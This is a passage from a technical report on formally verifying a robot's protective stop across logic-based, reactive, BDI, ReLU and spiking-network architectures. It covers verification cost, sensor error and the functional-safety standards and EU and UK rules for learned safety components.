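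The verifier searches the firing patterns of all neurons over all steps, so the search can grow with the number of neurons and the number of steps. A counterexample gives the input spikes and the potential of each neuron at each step. It might show that the "stop" neuron only reaches 0.98 when its threshold is 1. The engineer can increase a weight, but the neuron may then also fire for distant obstacles and stop the robot for no reason. The verifier has to answer the query again after any change to the weights, the leak, the code or the number of steps. The proof about the ten steps still holds on a slower chip, but the slower chip may use up the margin.

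### Why tools examine far fewer than 2⁶⁴ cases

A network with 64 ReLU units has up to 2⁶⁴ activation patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Checking a billion of them per second would take 585 years. Over ten steps, 64 spiking neurons can have up to 2⁶⁴⁰ firing patterns, about 4.6 × 10¹⁹².

Most of these patterns cannot occur. If distance is the only input and all 64 ReLU units are in one layer, each unit switches at most once as the distance increases. The switching points divide the range into at most 65 intervals, each with a single pattern. With two inputs, the maximum is 2,081 patterns, and with five it is 8.3 million.

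In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for deeper networks. They convert a ReLU network that chooses between fixed actions into a decision tree that chooses the same action as the network for every input. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the widest layer. None of their conversions took longer than a minute, including that of a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

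Bound propagation reduces the number of patterns further. If it shows that 54 of the 64 units cannot switch while the reading is between 0 and 0.4 metres, at most 1,024 remain.

A deterministic spiking network that always starts in the same state cannot produce more firing patterns than it has possible input patterns. When distance is the only input, the one-spike code has four dangerous input patterns. If the chip clears all potentials before each decision, the engineer can check the rule completely by running the network four times, however many neurons it has. With a rate code, in which at least six spikes in ten steps mean "within 0.4 metres", there are 386 dangerous patterns. Adding four more inputs that can take any value raises the count to 40,000 for the one-spike code and about 4 × 10¹⁴ for the rate code.

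Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, prove that one-spike codes have a general advantage over rate codes for robustness properties, because an attacker has exponentially fewer ways to alter the input when there are at least eight steps. According to their theory, verification time should not depend on the number of steps, but in their experiments it grew exponentially. They suspected that the solver was the cause and proposed searching directly for counterexamples, which gives the same answers without a solver.

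Measured times can still grow much more slowly than the worst case. The pendulum analysis by Gupta and colleagues took 0.19 seconds for four steps, 68 seconds for ten and 2.8 hours for twenty. From four steps to twenty, the time grew by a factor of about 53,000, or roughly 2¹⁶, while the number of on-or-off patterns of the 50 hidden neurons grew by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰⁰.

### Experiments that compare two architectures

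Few experiments verify the same task in different architectures. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) compared a neural network with a decision tree on the video game Pong. A decision tree consists of nested if-then rules, so it resembles a reactive program. Both received measurements such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs. For five game states, the researchers calculated how much the inputs could change before the network or tree chose a different action.

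The tree had 769 nodes, and each calculation took less than 2.9 seconds. For the network, four calculations took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth reached the one-hour limit, even though the group asked for a less precise answer. But the group trained this network separately from the tree. Modern verifiers are also much faster than Reluplex, the one the group used, so the gap may have narrowed.

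Bastani and colleagues also checked whether a smaller tree could lose a simplified Pong. A solver found that the paddle might oscillate and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The group found the part of the tree that chose the wrong action and added one node to correct it. The solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds. The original network did not fail in this case, but the group could not tell whether it failed in others.

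Chang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their trees and networks always choose the same actions. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network for a car that has to climb out of a valley, and up to twice as fast for a pole balanced on a cart. But both forms became slow to verify over many control steps. When the solver handled all the steps of the car's run at once, verification took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps for a network with a single hidden unit, and beyond 64 steps for the equivalent three-leaf tree. The stopping rule avoids this problem because the braking calculation covers what happens after the decision.

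Neither study includes a logic-based robot, a BDI agent or a spiking network. Gupta and colleagues don't report how long the original ReLU versions of their spiking controllers took to verify. The rest of the comparison is therefore inferred from separate studies, which cover different robots and properties. For instance, the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues lists Gwendolen with rescue robots, satellites and aircraft, and Quartz with the off-road vehicle RAVON.

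### A reading that is 0.1 metres too long

Now suppose that every distance reading is 0.1 metres too long. At one decision, the obstacle is 0.31 metres away, the reading is 0.41 and the robot drives on. At the next, the obstacle is 0.21 metres away, the reading is 0.31 and the robot commands a stop. It needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 0.4 metres per second. If the timing of the decisions is random, half of all approaches at top speed end in a collision.

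All five proofs remain correct. At a reading of 0.41, the axiom allows the robot to drive, Halt sends nothing, and the agent does not believe "too close". The same reading lies outside the input region of the ReLU query. In the spiking network, it produces a spike at step 5, which the query for that network does not cover either.

None of the proofs includes the true distance. To include it, the engineer must assume that a reading never exceeds the true distance by more than e metres. The threshold then has to be at least 0.35 + e metres. For an error of 0.1 metres, that is 0.45 metres, or 0.5 metres with the original margin.

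The simplest repair is to subtract 0.1 metres from each reading before it reaches the decision-maker. All five proofs then apply unchanged. Raising the threshold is almost as easy for the axiom, Halt and the abstraction engine, because only one number has to change. A ReLU network that learned to stop at 0.4 metres would probably need retraining. The spiking network's code can represent a threshold of 0.5 metres but not 0.45, because each step stands for 0.1 metres. Both repairs require someone to measure the error, because checking the decision-maker again would not reveal it.

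### When the distance comes from a camera

If a separate network estimates the distance from a camera image, the five decision rules and their proofs can stay the same. The limit on the network's error is hard to justify, because the error may be small for a chair in good light and large for a glass door. A single overestimate can cause a collision, because the robot travels 0.1 metres before its next decision, which is twice the margin.

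To claim that fewer than one image in a million leads to such an error, the engineer needs about three million independent test images without one, by the 3/n rule. At ten decisions per second, one error in a million still means one about every 28 hours of driving, though most of these would occur with no obstacle nearby. But if the network gets one image wrong, it may also get the next few wrong, because they look almost the same. The engineer has to measure the errors again after changing the camera or retraining the network.

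If a single network turns the image directly into a command, the axiom, Halt and the BDI plan can't be used, because they need an explicit distance or belief. A ReLU or spiking network can still do this, but the engineer can't write down the query, because no formula defines the images that show an obstacle within 0.4 metres.

The small number of inputs no longer limits the search either. An image from the MetaRoom benchmark has 5,376 values, enough for 64 ReLU units in one layer to produce all 2⁶⁴ activation patterns. If each value is encoded as one spike in one of ten time steps, a spiking network could receive 10⁵³⁷⁶ different images.

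The table below compares the work of checking the stopping rule in the five architectures, for a robot with a distance reading. Each one also needs the braking calculation and a justified limit on the reading error.

| Part of the burden | Logic-based | Reactive | BDI | ReLU network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the property | A precondition for every action that moves the robot forwards | A condition on motor commands and their timing | A formula about beliefs and actions | A range of readings and a comparison of scores | A spike code, a set of input spikes and a deadline |
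| Modelling the surroundings | Everything that can change the reading | Possible readings and message delays | Every combination of percepts | A range for each input | Every input spike pattern and starting potential |
| Computing the answer (worst case) | 2ⁿ states for n yes-or-no facts | Product of all module, timer and message states | All combinations of beliefs, events and plan positions | 2⁶⁴ patterns for 64 units | 2⁶⁴⁰ patterns for 64 neurons over ten steps |
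| Tying the model to the robot | Show that the robot refuses impossible actions and deduces in time | Show that the real modules and timers match the model | Check the abstraction engine and the length of a cycle; the agent program itself is what AJPF checks | Account for rounding on the robot's chip | Account for weights, potentials and step length on the chip |
| Repeating after a change | Search again after adding an action | Check the network again after adding a layer | Check again after changing a plan, but not after changing the threshold | Answer the whole query again after any training | Answer the query again after changing weights, code or number of steps |

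## What standards and regulators ask of each architecture

A proof of the stopping rule is only part of the case for letting a robot work near people. The manufacturer usually also has to convince an assessor that the robot needs this rule, that the stop is reliable enough, and that the evidence applies to the robot it wants to sell.

### From a hazard to a safety case

Engineers start by listing hazards, such as a warehouse robot driving into a person. For each hazard, they choose safety functions to prevent the accident and decide how often each function may fail. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A function that has to act no more than once a year must fail on fewer than one demand in 10 at SIL 1, one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL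 4. Functions that act more often have limits on failures per hour instead.

In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen derives the required safety integrity level (SIL) from the accident rate that a company will tolerate. Suppose a robot's navigation software steers it toward a person once every two years, and the person gets out of the way nine times out of ten. Without a protective stop, the robot would hit someone about once in 20 years. If the company tolerates one collision in 2,000 years, the stop may fail on at most one demand in 100, so it needs to meet SIL 2. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so it doesn't hold if the navigation software and the stop share a lidar.

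Engineers calculate the probability of random hardware faults, such as a broken wire. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. IEC 61508 therefore recommends techniques for specifying, writing and testing software, with stricter recommendations at higher safety integrity levels. A neural network that overlooks people in wheelchairs also fails systematically, even if wheelchairs are rare where the robot operates.

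The engineers then write a safety requirements specification, which includes the reading that triggers each function, the response time and the safe state. For the robot in the previous section, these would be a reading of 0.4 metres, a command in less than 0.05 seconds and a standstill. Traceability means an assessor can follow each requirement to the design, code and tests, and each of these back to a requirement. A safety case combines this evidence into an argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use and place.

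### Where a trained network breaks the chain

An engineer can trace a requirement to the axiom, the Halt module or the BDI plan that implements it. For a trained network, the engineer can trace the requirement to the training images, training procedure and test set, but not to particular weights.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in India by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), assesses how well each software technique in IEC 61508 suits AI. It separates general-purpose code, such as matrix multiplication libraries, from the trained model. Most of the techniques work for the libraries, but many are hard to apply to the model.

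The difficulties start with the specification. TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians, which would have to cover every case, including a person in a wheelchair. Standards for safety sensors avoid this problem by defining detection in measurable terms, for instance that a certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a given tolerance. Such a definition applies whether or not the sensor contains a neural network. It makes a distance sensor easier to specify, but engineers can't use it to work out which training images will be enough to meet the specification.

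Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, loses most of its value. For the line "if too close or tilted, then stop", a strict measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough: one in which neither condition holds, and one for each condition alone. If a test is missing, the engineer knows which part of the rule is untested.

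The program that runs a ReLU network is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. A single image that makes one unit active and another inactive can run every line and produce both outcomes of the comparison with zero, which gives 100% coverage. The same test would still reach 100% with random numbers in place of all the weights. Coverage measures the paths through the code and not the weights, which the network's decisions depend on. TR 5469 notes that such measures are less expressive for a model than for traditional code, and that adequate coverage of the possible inputs is hard to achieve.

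Symbolic robots have a milder version of this problem. A planner, a BDI interpreter or a behaviour-tree library is also a general program, and the robot's behaviour depends on the description, plans or tree that it loads. Testing every line of the interpreter does not test the plans. But each plan has a meaning of its own, so engineers can measure coverage of the plans directly, for example by checking that the tests make each action succeed at least once and fail at least once.

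Spiking networks store potentials between steps, which conflicts with another technique on the list, keeping little or no information from one step to the next. The list also includes formal proof, which TR 5469 describes as possible for parts of an AI application but hardly possible for the whole. This matches the results for small controllers and VLAs.

After a change, engineers re-verify the changed module, then the modules it affects, and sometimes the whole system. In a behaviour tree, the changed module may be a single branch, although the change can affect more than that branch. Engineers can re-verify a retrained neural network only as a whole. TR 5469 suggests planning for changes from the start, with a protocol that lists the events that may trigger a change and what to do after each.

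### What IEC 61508 allows

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, it does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The table entry is narrower than this summary suggests. Its title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which fits fault-repair software better than a network that recognises people. A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor, but some other safety standards forbid AI, as TR 5469 points out.

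TR 5469 itself replaces the single verdict with a classification. It first considers how the robot uses the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety function | A network whose output triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | A network that diagnoses worn brakes |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | A language model that writes proofs about the stop's code |
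| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A driving policy that makes stops more frequent |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A speech interface on a separate computer |

TR 5469 then sorts the technology into classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II also needs other methods, such as additional tests and monitoring. According to TR 5469, there were no known adequate methods for Class III in 2024, except at level D, where the AI cannot affect safety. It places deep-learning models in Class II or III. For example, it puts a camera network that detects pedestrians for a car in Class II. A VLA probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can yet state most of the properties it should have.

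A policy can therefore still affect safety when a shield is in place, because a reckless policy makes the shield act more often. TR 5469 gives this as its example for level C. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a new policy that heads for people 100 times as often. To keep collisions at one every 2,000 years, the stop can fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. An engineer could make the proof independent of the policy by assuming that the policy constantly demands a stop, but the stop would then have to be far more reliable.

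Another example in TR 5469 resembles the warehouse robot in this report. It is a mobile platform that carries materials, and its safety functions are isolated from its navigation software. For the protective stop, a network turns camera images into a depth image. Conventional software converts this into a three-dimensional view and checks whether anything is too close. Only the network and its depth image count as AI at level A1, and existing standards cover the rest. This keeps the learned part small, but the conventional check cannot detect an obstacle that is missing from the depth image. The engineers still have to show that the training images represent the warehouse and that the network handles disturbed images.

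*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reported that the revision of IEC 61508 would not cover AI. Experts were still writing TR 5469 at the time, and the plan has since changed. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) says the main parts of the third edition should appear in 2027, with some provision for "non-deterministic algorithms" but little detail. That term doesn't fit an ordinary ReLU network well, because the same image always gives the same output, apart from rounding differences between machines.

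More detail should come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series that develops TR 5469 into a technical specification. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a guide for developers who build AI into safety functions. Voting and comments closed on 10 April 2026 for the part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence – Functional Safety and AI – Part 3*. The series may not solve the problem. In a conference abstract, the safety consultancy exida concedes that the work is taking longer than expected, and asks whether the proposed methods are suitable or whether crucial ones are still missing.

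### Industrial robots and aircraft

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the main changes in its 2025 edition include clearer functional-safety requirements, two classes of robots with different requirements, a test of the maximum force a robot arm can exert, and cybersecurity rules. These requirements concern the robot's safety functions, so an engineer has to meet them whichever architecture chooses the robot's tasks.

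ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the risk also depends on the tool and the workplace, which the second part of the standard covers. *Robotics* excludes household robots, service robots that the public can approach, medical robots, and robots that work underwater, in the air or in space. It therefore does not cover the kitchen robots that researchers test with VLAs.

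IEEE 7009-2024 is a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Fail-safe design depends on the safe state defined in the requirements specification, and that state can be hard to choose if stopping is not safe.

Aviation authorities also rely heavily on the link between requirements and code. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed "learning assurance" for trained models, with evidence about the data, the training process and how well the model handles new inputs. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. If a BDI agent replaces the pilot, engineers can trace each of its plans to a requirement. But they still need an accepted list of what a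 pilot must do, including the airmanship requirements that Webster and colleagues collected in interviews.

### European machinery law

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of most machines may assess conformity themselves, but an independent body must assess certain products. These include safety components, and systems built into machines, that have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to perform a safety function.

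The architecture of a safety function can therefore affect whether a robot needs third-party assessment before it goes on the market. A protective stop needs this assessment if a network that continues to learn in service triggers it. A stop triggered by a fixed BDI plan or a conventional controller does not need it for this reason, even if a large network chooses the robot's route. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that learned at the factory and no longer changes. A narrow reading would exempt most of the networks in the earlier sections, although they pose the same specification and coverage problems.

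The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. It originally applied alongside machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the AI Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational safety, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

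The dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the uses listed in the AI Act, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products still directly under the Act; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

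The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports the entry into force. Independent bodies may therefore have to assess self-evolving safety components for up to 18 months before the new AI requirements for machinery apply. Until specific standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use the relevant AI Act standards to show that they comply. The European Union cites delays to these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

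The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". According to its introductory text, an AI system performs a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that only optimises a delivery route doesn't perform one, even inside a dangerous machine. This definition fits the practice of separating a robot's ordinary software from its protective stop. However, the definition depends on the provider's stated purpose, while TR 5469 also covers whether the ordinary software indirectly affects the stop.

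### Dividing up a nuclear robot

In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sets safety goals and leaves the operator to show how a design meets them. For software with a safety function, the regulator expects evidence both that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent checks of the finished product support confidence in it. The more the plant's safety depends on the software, the more evidence the operator should provide.

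*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the research hub Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN), recommends ranking each component of a robot by its importance to safety and using the strongest verification methods on the most important ones. An operator can then have formal proofs for the robot's critical decisions without needing them for the rest of the system.

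In a robot that inspects stored waste, as in the Safe-ROS project, the part that can cut power to the wheels is the most important, so it should be simple and be proved correct. The operator could use model checking for the program that decides where to go, and simulations and physical tests for the whole robot. The RAIN principles recommend combining these methods so that each can cover gaps in the others.

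If a network identifies the waste drums, the RAIN principles call for a more analysable "governor" between its output and the motors, possibly on separate hardware. They also recommend measuring how often the network misclassifies objects and testing whether small changes to an image alter the result. If the robot uses a planner, people who know the building should help write the planner's description of the world.

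The white paper compares choosing an architecture to choosing a programming language for safety-critical software, where ease of verification should be a key factor. It says agents are likely to be easier to verify formally than machine learning, and recommends opaque learned components only where they are necessary. It also advises against learning after deployment unless there is no alternative. These are researchers' recommendations, not legal requirements. The preference for agents is reasonable for the decisions of a robot with a short list of tasks, but less useful for recognising a corroded drum, because that task is hard to write as a set of plans.

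Some of the advice applies to any architecture. Operators should keep existing physical barriers at first, retain remote control as a backup, and automate a few tasks at a time. A program can advise a human operator before it controls anything important. The verification tools also need checking, and for high assurance the RAIN principles suggest comparing more than one. The incorrect results in the neural-network competitions support this advice.

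Under one principle, people should come near the robot only after someone has demonstrated that it cannot harm them under any circumstances, including failures. This is much stricter than a SIL, which accepts a small probability of failure, and none of the proofs in the earlier sections covers every circumstance. An operator might meet the principle by building a robot too weak and slow to hurt anyone, but a heavy robot would have to stay behind a barrier.

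### Should rules name techniques or demand evidence?

IEC 61508 lists techniques, while the British nuclear regulator mostly asks for evidence that a design achieves its goals. Each approach has a serious weakness when applied to robots that learn.

IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate how often a safety function will fail, but it also sets a fixed requirement for hardware, which must tolerate a minimum number of faults even if the calculated failure rate is already low enough. Lundteigen explains the fixed requirement as a safeguard against calculations that use optimistic failure rates. A similar requirement for learned components could stop a manufacturer from claiming SIL 2 for a camera network based on a convenient set of test images. Fixed requirements also help different assessors reach the same verdict.

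But a named technique can become meaningless when the technology changes, as code coverage does for a network with random weights. The lists also change slowly. IEC 61508 did not get official guidance on object-oriented languages such as C++ until 2025, and Gofore notes that many developers were already following those practices. Revising ISO 10218 took nearly eight years (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025), which is longer than VLAs have existed.

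According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, British authorities normally accept conformity with recognised standards, but where none exists, a developer can argue for safety from first principles. The IET expects AI to need such arguments because AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards. It also acknowledges that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI. Similarly, Gofore notes that nobody has settled how much statistical testing is enough. A rule that requires only "sufficient evidence" therefore leaves each assessor to decide what is sufficient, and the manufacturer may know far more about the network than the assessor does.

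IEC 61508 already lets manufacturers replace part of a fixed requirement with evidence. If they have extensive records of how a device has failed in service, they can use a different method to determine how many faults the hardware must tolerate. They could build up similar records for a network, but it would be hard to justify applying those records to a retrained version.

For the warehouse robot, combining the two approaches seems most workable. A rule could require an independent stop with a calculated braking distance, whatever architecture chooses the route. If that stop relies on a camera network, no existing list of techniques is enough, so the manufacturer should also have to measure the network's errors in warehouses like the one where the robot will work.
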